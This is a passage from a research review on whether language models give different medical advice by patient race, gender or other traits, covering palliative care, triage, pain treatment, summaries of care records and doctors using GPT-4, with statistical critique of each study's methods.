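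All three graders thought the two patients should get similar answers and saw a stereotype in the second answer. Two also thought it could lead to opioids being withheld. One grader was unsure why the answer for the Hispanic patient mentioned fear of addiction.

The second answer can be defended. Some patients refuse opioids because they fear addiction, and a doctor who asks about this may be able to reassure them and relieve their pain. Good palliative care includes learning what patients and families believe. One grader also faulted the answer for not explaining the social causes of unequal care, so a model could lose marks both for bringing up ethnicity and for saying too little about it.

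But the question did not mention this patient's beliefs. A White patient may be just as afraid of addiction, yet GPT-4o did not suggest asking about it. If the advice is good, GPT-4o should have included it in both answers. Average differences between groups in what patients want, such as those in the American cancer cohort, are a reason to ask every patient rather than guess from ethnicity.

The second answer is therefore better described as stereotyping than as a refusal of care. Its lack of advice on drugs and doses may matter more in practice, because a doctor with little experience of opioids would learn less from it. The short question may also have exaggerated the effect, because a model may treat ethnicity as part of what the doctor is asking about when the question mentions little besides the patient's ethnicity and pain. A full hospital record would contain hundreds of other details.

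### Responding to what the patient says

Different advice is easier to justify when it follows from the patient's own wishes. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 respond to such wishes in two cases, a patient on chemotherapy and one with chest discomfort. Basu added a statement from the patient, for instance that quality of life mattered more than length of life, and asked each model to rate from 1 to 5 how aggressive its recommended treatment was.

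When the patient's wishes were not stated, the average rating was 3.5 for GPT-5.2, 3.0 for DeepSeek, and 2.0 for both Claude and Gemini. When wishes were stated, all four models acknowledged them every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. The paper reports this as 3–7% of the largest possible shift, but on a scale with a four-point range it is 13–27%. Ratings moved in the expected direction in all relevant comparisons for DeepSeek, 75% for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and 62.5% for Gemini.

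The scale may explain part of the weak response, because a model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point. The ranking of the models is also very uncertain because the experiment used only two cases and ran each prompt once. But if models do respond weakly to stated wishes, a patient who clearly refuses CPR could get much the same advice as one who wants it, and a test that changes only race would not detect this.

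### What the palliative care study leaves out

Akhras and colleagues did not test gender. If the 60 pairs that changed a single characteristic were divided evenly among the characteristics, only about 20 changed ethnicity alone, and these covered three minority groups and four subjects. That is too few pairs to measure how GPT-4o treats Black patients in particular.

The study also did not measure whether the model would recommend a DNR order. Its closest questions are about advance care planning in general, such as whether a cancer patient under 30 is too young for it. A biased answer could affect which patients have a conversation about resuscitation, but it would not show whether the model would favor a DNR order for them.

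Some comparisons by age and diagnosis are also hard to interpret. A careful doctor may start a 90-year-old on a lower opioid dose than a 30-year-old, and may plan earlier with a patient who has dementia, before the patient loses the ability to decide. In 91% of their ratings, the graders thought the ideal answers should be the same, so a difference could be good medicine for some pairs.

GPT-4o is an old model, so the results may not apply to its successors. The researchers also didn't ask doctors the same questions, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o was more or less biased than the doctors it might advise.

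### Choosing whom to save

In *Inherent Bias in Large Language Models*, Ayoub, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play doctors who were short of supplies and could save only one patient. The prompt gave the patients equivalent diagnoses and equal chances of surviving the acute illness, and it required the model to choose one.

In the main test, the eight patients were every combination of Black or White, male or female, and 16 or 75 years old. The researchers changed the description of the doctor, asked each version 1,000 times and shuffled the order of the patients. Without bias, each patient would be chosen about 12.5% of the time, and each column below would show about 50%. These totals come from adding up the published results for individual patients:

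| Simulated doctor | Chose a White patient | Chose a female patient | Chose a 16-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 70% | 42% | 88% |
| White | 93% | 43% | 81% |
| Black | Under 3% | 36% | 88% |
| Male | 72% | 16% | 89% |
| Female | 54% | 79% | 88% |
| Liberal Democratic | 6% | 64% | 85% |
| Conservative Republican | 90% | 20% | 77% |

GPT-4 usually chose patients who resembled the doctor it was playing. With no description of the doctor, it favored White, male and especially young patients. The figures for the Black doctor add up to 101.8%, so at least one must be a misprint, but this hardly affects these findings.

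The preference for White patients was less consistent in a second test, where all the patients were 40 and their political party was given. The doctor with no description chose a White Republican 38% of the time but a White Democrat only 18%, and chose a Black Republican and a Black Democrat about 22% each.

All 1,000 answers to each question came from one model answering one prompt, although the paper describes them as coming from 1,000 different doctors. That many answers show that GPT-4 had a stable preference in that situation, but not that the preference would stay the same if the prompt were reworded. Telling the model to be a "conservative Republican physician" also leads it to play a character, so those answers may reflect how GPT-4 portrays such doctors more than the advice it would give a real one.

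### Why a forced choice differs from a DNR decision

Forcing a model to choose between patients can turn a tiny preference into a large disparity. Suppose a model rates one patient's need for treatment at 90 out of 100 and another's at 89. It recommends treating both when asked about each separately, but picks the first every time when asked to save only one.

A DNR decision concerns one patient, who is not competing with anyone. The patient's wishes should normally settle it, but Ayoub and colleagues' prompt included no wishes and assumed that every patient would benefit from being saved. A doctor can also talk to the patient before deciding, which GPT-4 could not do.

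If GPT-4's preference for saving White patients did affect its advice on resuscitation, we might expect it to recommend fewer DNR orders for them. American hospital records show the opposite pattern, so the experiment provides no evidence that GPT-4 learned the disparity in those records.

Models may avoid choosing between patients if they can. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which tested moral judgments about patients' health behavior, models left the choice to chance in 82.6% of trials, while most human participants (67.6%) chose one particular patient. The patients did not differ by race, but the result suggests that Ayoub and colleagues might have found smaller gaps if they had offered a random draw.

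A newer model showed the opposite racial preference. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model in October 2025 on 30,618 choices, each between two patients. The choices concerned limited services such as home monitoring, social work and specialist appointments, not survival. The prompt stated that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit.

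The odds of being chosen were about eight times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 2.35 times as high for women as for men. The model also chose the patient presented first 76.6% of the time. This order effect helps explain why being Black raised the probability of selection by only 16 percentage points, averaged over both positions. Without the order effect, an odds ratio of eight would raise the probability from 50% to about 89%.

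Gandhi and Balas think the forced choice probably amplified these differences. They could not tell whether the preferences came from the model's original training, its later training to behave well or its reading of the prompt. The two experiments used different models, services and instructions, so the reversal can't be attributed to newer models alone.

### The missing experiment on code status

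*Putting AI to the Test*, from the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine, describes an experiment that comes close to asking models about DNR orders. The experiment gave five chatbots three ethical problems, one of them about withdrawing care, to see how well they handle such dilemmas. It did not test whether their advice changes with the patient's race or gender.

*Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare* gave nine models 100 clinical scenarios, with and without 53 social and demographic descriptions of the patient, and asked for a yes-or-no choice between two ethical principles, such as respecting a patient's autonomy and avoiding harm. These principles often conflict in decisions about life support, but preferring one is not the same as making a recommendation about resuscitation. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based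 ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) found demographic biases in predictions of death in intensive care. Such predictions are not advice about DNR orders, though they could influence it.

A direct experiment would be a counterfactual test using realistic cases in which doctors might reasonably disagree. Only some versions would include the patient's wishes. Researchers would let the model answer that the doctor should ask the patient first, and would count those answers separately. Otherwise, a model that more often advises a conversation with White patients could look the same as one that more often recommends DNR orders for them.

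The experiment would also have to be much larger than the palliative care study. Researchers would need about 1,700 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the model recommended DNR orders for 25% of White patients and 21% of Black patients, which is roughly the gap in early orders after cardiac arrest. Comparing matched versions of the same case could reduce that number, but asking about a few cases hundreds of times would not be enough, because the result might depend on those particular cases.

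## Experiments that change only the patient's race or gender

In some tests but not others, chat models recommend different care for patients who differ only in race, sex or another personal characteristic. In the largest test, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models and found differences in all nine. In a detailed test of pain treatment recommendations published in November 2026, Young and Matthews found almost no differences, and the few they found favored Black patients.

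None of these studies included decisions about do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders. Pain treatment is still a good test of whether models inherit human disparities, because the direction of the human disparity is fairly clear, at least for race. Black patients usually receive less pain relief than White patients.

### Stereotypes in invented patients

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4*, had GPT-4 invent patients with various diseases and compared the patients' race and gender with American statistics. GPT-4 made too many of the patients Black, especially for diseases stereotypically associated with Black people, such as sarcoidosis and high blood pressure.

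*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each model wrote 1,000 cases for each of 18 diseases.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients' share compared with real patients (median) | 15 points too high | 44 points too high | 31 points too high |
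| Diseases with a racial group more than 20 points off | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Diseases with the gender balance more than 20 points off | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The reasoning models did no better than GPT-4 on race, and probably did worse. The comparison is imperfect because Docking and colleagues took GPT-4's figures from the earlier study instead of rerunning the model.

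A model can produce such errors by choosing a typical patient every time. Suppose 60% of people with a disease are women. A model that always picks the more common sex will make all 1,000 of its cases women, overstating their share by 40 percentage points, although each case is plausible by itself. Both models exaggerated the share of whichever sex was more common, which fits this explanation. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning often included the claim that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group but never included actual figures.

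These experiments show that the models associate diseases with race and gender, but not that they would treat two patients with the same disease differently.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

Omar and colleagues tested the treatment advice of nine models in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They used 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient. The descriptions covered race, gender, sexuality, income and housing, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

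The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review that summarizes the study, reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. The models also recommended advanced scans, such as CT or MRI, more often for patients described as high-income than for those described as low- or middle-income. The differences appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple testing.

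For Black patients, this is a tendency toward more treatment, which can also be harmful. An unnecessary procedure carries risks, and a doctor who suspects a mental health problem may take longer to find a physical one. UCSF notes that the differences did not match what real doctors would recommend. The disparity for patients with low incomes was the more familiar one of fewer scans for the same symptoms.

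*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) also found gaps that depended on the combination of a patient's sex and race.

### Forced choices between two patients

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reported strong racial bias in ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of DeepSeek. One test made the model assign each word in a list, such as "reliable" or "resistant", to one of two groups, for example White patients or Black patients.

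The score is the share of favorable words assigned to White patients plus the share of unfavorable words assigned to Black patients, minus 1. A model that assigns all the favorable words to White patients and all the unfavorable ones to Black patients scores 1. If it assigns three out of five words of each kind this way, it scores 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Random answers average 0. The ten models averaged 0.38 across 24 topics and 0.61 on the topics about race. GPT-4o scored 0.997 on words about whether patients follow treatment.

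In another test, the model wrote short profiles of two patients, one White and one Black, and then chose which was more likely to be called "adherent" and which "resistant". Across all topics, 66.4% of these choices followed the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In one example, GPT-4o made up a Black patient who had expressed distrust, then gave that distrust as the reason for its choice.

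Neither test let the model answer that there was no difference. The prompts contained no facts about how the patients behaved, so only race distinguished them, and any consistent choice between groups counts as bias. Jia and colleagues shuffled the order of the groups, so the scores reflect associations in the models and not a tendency to pick whichever group comes first. But these associations might never affect a model's answers if it could choose "neither" or had a real patient record.

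The study's abstract also says that stronger associations predicted discriminatory decisions, but its results show the opposite. For race, a one-point higher association score went with about one-sixth the odds of a stereotyped decision (odds ratio 0.166). The researchers acknowledge this in the body of the paper and suggest that obvious bias triggers the models' safety training. An error in how they coded the decisions could also produce this result. Either way, the study does not support using word associations to predict which models will discriminate.

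Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how much it matters whether a model can declare a tie. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the names indicated race and gender. The models declared a tie every time they ranked four copies of the same file under names associated with different races, and every time the copies differed only in a hobby or neighborhood.

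Vohra and Ravikiran allowed the models to rank files as tied. Banning ties would have forced the models to rank one identical file above another, creating differences that did not appear when ties were allowed. Many of these would probably have come from the order in which the files were listed. When files differed in quality, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, though the gap between the two effects could be due to chance.

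Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether models favor Black applicants when rating them one at a time but penalize them in rankings, as an earlier study of charitable aid had suggested for some minority groups. They chose this as their main test before collecting data, so they could not pick the most striking comparison afterward. They found no such reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction.

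The triage results are less certain than the hiring results. They come from 12 invented cases and do not rule out a penalty as large as 0.232 places in the rankings, which is more than three times the largest penalty in the aid study.

In a separate session, the researchers asked the models what each request had been for. Answering in their own words, the models described the requests as tests of bias or fairness 89% of the time when the files were identical, but only 2% of the time when the files also differed in quality. A model may answer more carefully if a request looks like a bias test, so a study with an obvious purpose can miss bias that would appear in ordinary use. However, the disguised rankings also showed no significant racial difference.

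### How often models change their answers anyway

Many studies report a flip rate, the share of cases in which a model's answer changes when the patient's race or gender changes. Answers also sometimes change when the same question is repeated, and the rate at which this happens is called the noise floor.

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 cases twice and changes 90 of its answers, a noise floor of 9%. When researchers change the patient from White to Black, it changes 100 answers, a flip rate of 10%. The extra ten could easily be due to chance. The direction of the changes is more informative. If 50 of the 100 changes gave the Black patient more treatment and 50 gave less, treatment was equally common in both groups. If 20 gave more and 80 gave less, treatment was six percentage points less common for Black patients.

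*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise floor of six models, meaning how often their answers differed when nothing about a case had changed. The models worked as agents, which handle a case in several steps. They went through 16 invented cases, from triage to prescribing and paperwork, up to ten times each. The main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave a different answer in 8.7% of comparisons between runs. Rates for other models ranged from 2.5% (Qwen3 4B) to 23.7% (Phi-3 mini).

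The floor also varied by decision. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, such as opioids. The higher floor may be partly due to a vague question, since the researchers gave the model no criteria for advising caution. Using the average floor for every decision could make ordinary variation in advice about controlled substances look like bias and hide a real change in intensive-care decisions.

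In a small pilot with four cases, the same team changed the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Six of 24 decisions changed, but five of 24 also changed when the patient's description stayed the same, so the six changes are not good evidence of bias. The team later found that it had worded one part of the reference prompts differently, which made the comparison flawed.

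A flip rate no higher than the noise floor does not prove that a model is fair. If a model recommends a treatment with probability *p*, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If it recommends the treatment with probability *p* for a White patient and *q* for a Black patient, the two answers will differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Here are the results for a model that recommends treatment for the White patient 50% of the time and for the Black patient 40% of the time:

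| Comparison | Chance that the answers differ |
|---|---|
| White patient, asked twice | 50% |
| Black patient, asked twice | 48% |
| White patient and Black patient | 50% |

The model is 10 percentage points less likely to treat the Black patient, yet its flip rate equals the noise floor for the White patient. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the flip rate is always the average of the two noise floors plus the square of the difference in the probability of treatment. Here, that is 0.49 + 0.1², or 0.50. The 10-point difference adds only one percentage point to the flip rate, so researchers should compare how often each group receives treatment instead of only counting how often the decision changes.

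The noise floor makes some earlier findings harder to interpret. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), by the same researchers as the pain study, tested five models on 18,714 triage cases drawn from real emergency records. Changing the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers, depending on the model. The study's 374,275 evaluations amount to one answer for each case, model and type of prompt, so there were no repeat runs. The lowest of these rates is within the range that Bellibatlu and colleagues found with nothing changed, and the highest is well above it, though the comparison is only approximate because the tasks were different. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the changes also tended to go in one direction, which random variation would not explain.

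Noise is less of a problem for the study by Omar and colleagues because they compared overall rates across a very large number of answers, where random changes in both directions mostly cancel out. They also ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, individual answers could still have changed often. A model could recommend a scan for 50 of 100 patients in every run, but for a different 50 each time.

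Researchers can reduce the noise by setting a model's temperature to 0, as Akhras and colleagues did with GPT-4o. In three of four models run on the researchers' own computer, this setting removed all disagreement between runs, but a model on a company's servers still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. If a hospital runs the model at its normal setting, a study at temperature 0 also tests a different system from the one patients would encounter.

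### The pain study

Older models showed bias in pain treatment. GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave different answers for different combinations of race and gender on Q-Pain, a set of pain cases published in 2021. Cameron Young and colleagues, who are not connected to the 2026 study, later tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real hospital cases and found that neither race nor sex affected the models' pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

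Young and Matthews extended this research to more models and to patients whose race is implied only by a name. They described each patient as a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman and compared every version with the White man. The prompt stated the patient's race and sex in half of the main tests and instead gave a name, such as Greg Baker or Lakisha Washington, in the other half.

The researchers first gave six cases, including a broken leg and a sickle cell crisis, to four models small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. In a trial run, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models mostly copied it. Because copying left no room for bias to appear, the researchers replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behavior. The models then rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. No difference between patients was statistically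 significant after correction.

The researchers then tested 17 models in 24 configurations (combinations of a model and its settings, such as reasoning on or off). Besides the original six cases, most configurations answered 50 cases from Q-Pain about whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. They analyzed 58,080 answers from this part of the study.

None of the 1,386 comparisons with the White man was significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. Before correction, 25 had a p-value below 0.05. We would expect fewer than 69 (5% of 1,386) by chance, because the six-case tests could rarely produce such a low p-value.

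With a weaker correction, which covered only the seven comparisons for the same configuration and question, six differences remained significant. All of them came from prompts that stated the patient's race:

| Configuration | Patient | Difference from the White man (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Black man | Pain rated 0.15 points higher (0.07–0.23) |
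| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | Pain rated 0.15 points higher (0.06–0.23) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | Opioid offered 10.3 percentage points more often (4.0–17.7) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black woman | Opioid offered 10.0 percentage points more often (3.3–17.3) |
| gpt-oss 120B, low reasoning effort | Black woman | Pain rated 0.16 points higher (0.07–0.25) |
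| Beam | Black woman | Pain rated 0.17 points higher (0.08–0.27) |

These differences run opposite to the disparity among human clinicians. When the prompt stated race, 15 of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients' pain, typically by 0.03 points. When names indicated race instead, 12 of the 17 did. The differences in pain ratings are too small to matter to a patient, but a 10-point difference in opioid offers could. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have taught models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this.

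The models' pain ratings also did not differ consistently between men and women. By contrast, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews tested several versions of Qwen without finding this pattern, so it may depend on the version or the question.

### What the opioid results could not exclude

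The pain ratings rule out any large bias in this task. On the Q-Pain cases, they exclude a difference of more than about a quarter of a point for every group and configuration. The opioid results are much less precise, with confidence intervals that included differences of up to about 20 percentage points on the six original cases.

The 50 Q-Pain cases narrowed this range. The study could rule out a gap of more than 10 points in opioid offers for 229 of 238 comparisons, but a gap of more than 5 points for only 170. For the choice of a high dose, it could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in 118, about half. Some of the models could therefore have an undetected disparity as large as the 7-point gap in pain medicine that one study found between male and female emergency patients.

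Many configurations also offered opioids to nearly everyone. In nine of the 17, the White man received an offer in at least 95% of answers, so it was almost impossible for another patient to receive more. The clinician who wrote the 50 Q-Pain cases considers offering a low dose the right answer in all of them. We can therefore learn little from the study about cases in which doctors could reasonably refuse an opioid. A patient's race may influence those decisions more, and decisions about resuscitation are often similarly uncertain.

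The patient's identity affected the recommendations far less than the choice of model did. Llama 3.2 3B recommended the high dose for the White man in 93% of its answers, while Gemma 3 12B did so in 6%. A copy of Gemma 3 12B on a company's servers also recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy of the same model on the researchers' computer. A hospital therefore can't assume that a published test of a model applies to the version it has installed.

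### How one name could have produced a false finding

With names in place of stated race, Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men. This could have been reported as a bias against White men, but the study used two names for each group, which pointed to another explanation:

| Name of the White man | Average pain rating | Average difference for the other seven groups |
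|---|---|---|
| Greg Baker | 7.67 | 0.133 points higher |
| Todd Walsh | 7.77 | 0.010 points higher |

Almost all the difference came from the name Greg Baker, which had the lowest rating of all 16 names. If the researchers had used only that name for White men, every other group would have appeared to get higher ratings. If they had used only Todd Walsh, the pattern would have nearly disappeared. In a study with only one Black man's name, an unusually low rating for that name could look like bias against Black men.

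Each average covers only 30 answers, and Young and Matthews did not test the difference between the names statistically, so the low rating could be due to chance. A name can also suggest a person's age, social class or home region. Using several names for each group makes it less likely that one of these associations will be mistaken for an effect of race.

### A triage study based on patients' outcomes

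Most counterfactual tests show whether a model's answer changes, but not whether the change would harm anyone. Jarrett, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information*, judged changes in triage priority against what happened to the patients. According to Young and Matthews, the study found harmful changes when a case mentioned psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, age or frequent visits to the emergency department, but none for race, language or insurance.

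Most of these details can be medically relevant, so a hospital can't prevent the harm by simply deleting them. A history of drug use, for example, may affect what is wrong with a patient and which drugs are safe. The findings are also consistent with research in which stigmatizing language in notes affected models' treatment choices far more than the patient's race did.

If one racial group is more often homeless or visits the emergency department more often, a harmful response to those facts will affect that group more. A test that changes only the patient's race will miss this disparity.

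### Prompts that tell models to ignore identity

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to let the patient's identity affect its answer. UCSF reports that in the study by Omar and colleagues, prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases. The other third did not improve, and some bias may remain even where it was reduced. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, calls such prompts promising but says that remedies need testing before clinical use.

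Jia and colleagues told models to be fair and impartial before the word-association test. GPT-4o's score fell by an average of 0.26 and DeepSeek's by 0.24, but DeepSeek's results varied so much between topics that its average drop could be due to chance. On the topic of patients' race, DeepSeek's score fell from 0.945 to 0.048. The model can easily avoid a stereotype in a word test when the prompt asks for fairness, but the same instruction might not change a decision based on a long medical record.

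The researchers also had GPT-4o review and correct DeepSeek's answers. This lowered the average score by 0.47 and reduced bias in three-quarters of the topics. A hospital could also have one model check another, but it would need to make sure the second model doesn't introduce its own errors.

*EQUITRIAGE* compared a standard prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, a debiasing prompt and a "blind" prompt. How well these three worked depended on the model. A hospital would therefore have to test a prompt on the model it uses, even if that prompt had worked on another model.

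Equal treatment alone also doesn't show that an instruction has worked. Suppose a model offers appropriate pain relief to 90% of White patients and 80% of Black patients. A new prompt makes it more cautious, and it offers relief to 80% of both groups. The gap has disappeared, but Black patients are no better off and some White patients are worse off. A prompt could also create a gap in the opposite direction, especially in models that already give Black patients slightly more treatment when race is mentioned.

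When race is irrelevant to a decision, removing it from the prompt is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it, although other clues to race will remain in the text. Sex and age are harder to leave out, because they affect the diagnosis of many illnesses.

### Why the results differ

The studies asked different questions, and their results for race conflict less than their conclusions suggest:

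| Study | What the models decided | How the test indicated race | Result for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | Emergency care | Stated | More urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health assessments |
| Jia and colleagues | Which of two groups or patients fits a description | Stated | More negative descriptions |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Triage, hiring and loans | Names | No significant difference |
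| Young and Matthews | Pain ratings and opioids | Stated or names | Almost no difference, with a few in their favor |

The studies disagree partly because they collected different numbers of answers. With nine models and 1,000 cases, Omar and colleagues had at least 9,000 answers to each question for each description of a patient. If these answers were independent, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points would be statistically significant. Young and Matthews had 150 pairs of answers for each comparison on the Q-Pain cases and often could not rule out a gap of 5 points. A small difference could therefore exist in both studies but be detectable only in the larger one.

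The sixfold difference in mental health assessments is too large for this explanation, but it concerned LGBTQIA+ patients. Young and Matthews did not study these patients, nor did they vary income or housing. The triage study by Jarrett and colleagues suggests that a model may treat Black and White patients alike and still respond strongly to other characteristics.

Some decisions also leave more room for bias than others. In the pain study, the medical details of the Q-Pain cases accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in each model's pain ratings. The decision to add a mental health assessment to an emergency visit is more open, so a single word about the patient could influence it more. Young and Matthews also required short answers in a fixed format, which may have suppressed differences that would appear in free text, such as the stereotyped advice about a Hispanic patient in the palliative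 care study.

Newer training could be another reason, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed bias on Q-Pain and more recent models mostly did not. But the reasoning models still showed stereotypes, inventing even more Black patients than GPT-4 did. Training may have changed how models respond to race when they recommend treatment without removing the underlying associations.

How a test indicates race can also matter. Young and Matthews cite Tonneau and colleagues (2026), who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different ways of indicating the same identity could lead to different conclusions about bias, even about its direction. Most clinical studies state the patient's race outright, although doctors' notes rarely do.

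Researchers could test which of these explanations is right by giving newer models the emergency cases used by Omar and colleagues, with race stated in some versions and implied by several names in others. They would need to repeat every prompt to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* says that the team behind the 2025 study planned to simulate longer clinical conversations and try models in hospitals, which would show whether the differences persist when a model has more information than a single short case provides.

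## Models that read real records or advise clinicians

Health and care services in the United States and Britain already use language models to write and summarize records. In a test on real care records from London, one of four models played down women's health problems, while another treated women and men alike. In a small randomized study, GPT-4's advice improved doctors' decisions about a White man and a Black woman by almost the same amount. The tools that most directly influence do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders, most of which are not language models, estimate a patient's risk of death and prompt clinicians to ask about end-of-life wishes.

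### Summaries of long-term care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used records that social workers in a London local authority wrote about older people between 2010 and 2020. Each record describes a person's care needs in 200 to 500 words. Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence and records that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy.

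Meta's Llama 3 then rewrote each record with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman kept a pair only if both versions had the same number of sentences and, apart from gendered words, the same number of words in each sentence. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women. The people in the records were 82.5 years old on average.

Four models summarized both versions of every record at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024. The other two, BART and T5, dated from 2019. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between women and men, and those of BART and T5 showed a few. Gemma's differed most:

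| Words in Gemma's summaries | Versions about women | Versions about men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Men's summaries contained only about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms than women's, but some pairs differed widely. In one pair, the summaries described the man as having "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman as having "subsequent health complications". In another, they described the man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and the woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care".

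Rickman checked the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases of any of the four models inventing a condition. Gemma had therefore mostly omitted women's problems rather than invented problems for men, possibly in part because it often opened a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes", which left less room for her diagnoses when the length was limited.

The word-count tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat every word as independent, even though many summaries describe the same record. But a separate analysis of tone that accounted for this repetition also found a difference, and the pattern recurred in about 400 invented records. Llama 3 had also corrected and rewritten the records, so it was summarizing its own wording, which may have helped it treat the two versions alike.

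### How a summary can change a decision

A care manager may read only the summary before deciding whom to visit first. If the man appears frailer than the woman, he may get an earlier visit or more hours of care, even though the model made no recommendation. Gemma's summaries of women were more positive in tone, but where services depend on need, a positive summary can mean less help. Rickman expects that meeting the person would correct some of this, but not all. The study did not test whether these differences would change staff decisions.

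A summary could affect resuscitation in the same way. Suppose a patient with advanced heart failure has told her doctor that she does not want CPR, but nobody has entered an order yet. The model summarizes this only as "a discussion of her care needs". If her heart stops that night, a doctor who has read only the summary will start CPR. A counterfactual test of recommendations would miss this error because the model made no recommendation.

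In *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information*, Ekbote, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) applied language models to goals-of-care notes, in which clinicians record conversations about what a patient wants treatment to achieve.

### Doctors who saw GPT-4's advice

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. They randomly assigned 25 doctors to see a White man and 25 to see a Black woman, both following the same script. The doctors did not know that others saw a different patient.

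Each doctor answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could change each answer after seeing GPT-4's advice. For the first two questions, every doctor read the same advice, which the researchers had generated beforehand. For the last two, doctors could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked.

| Patient | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Average gain, out of four questions |
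|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 0.72 |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 0.70 |

The gains were almost identical and did not differ significantly (p = 0.88). Doctors did better with the Black woman than with the White man both before and after the advice. Goh and colleagues could not explain this, and an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in doctors' answers. They suggest the doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching.

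With only 50 doctors, the study could have missed a large difference between the two groups in how much the advice helped. If doctors' gains had a standard deviation of 0.8 questions, a study with 25 doctors in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.63 questions, or 16 percentage points. That is almost as large as the average gain, which was about 18 points. Even with nearly equal gains in the sample, a true difference of up to about 11 points in either direction would be compatible with the results. The paper's conclusion that the advice did not introduce or worsen bias is therefore too strong.

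The patients also differed in both race and sex, so opposite effects could have canceled out. Every doctor read the same advice for the first two questions, so those questions tested how doctors respond to advice, not whether GPT-4 gives different advice about different patients. The researchers checked that separately by adding and removing the patient's race and gender, and GPT-4's suggestions changed little.

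Its suggestions were less stable over time. The correct answer to the triage question was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, which only 12% of the doctors chose at first. GPT-4 recommended this in 2023, but by May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead.

### Tools that estimate the risk of death

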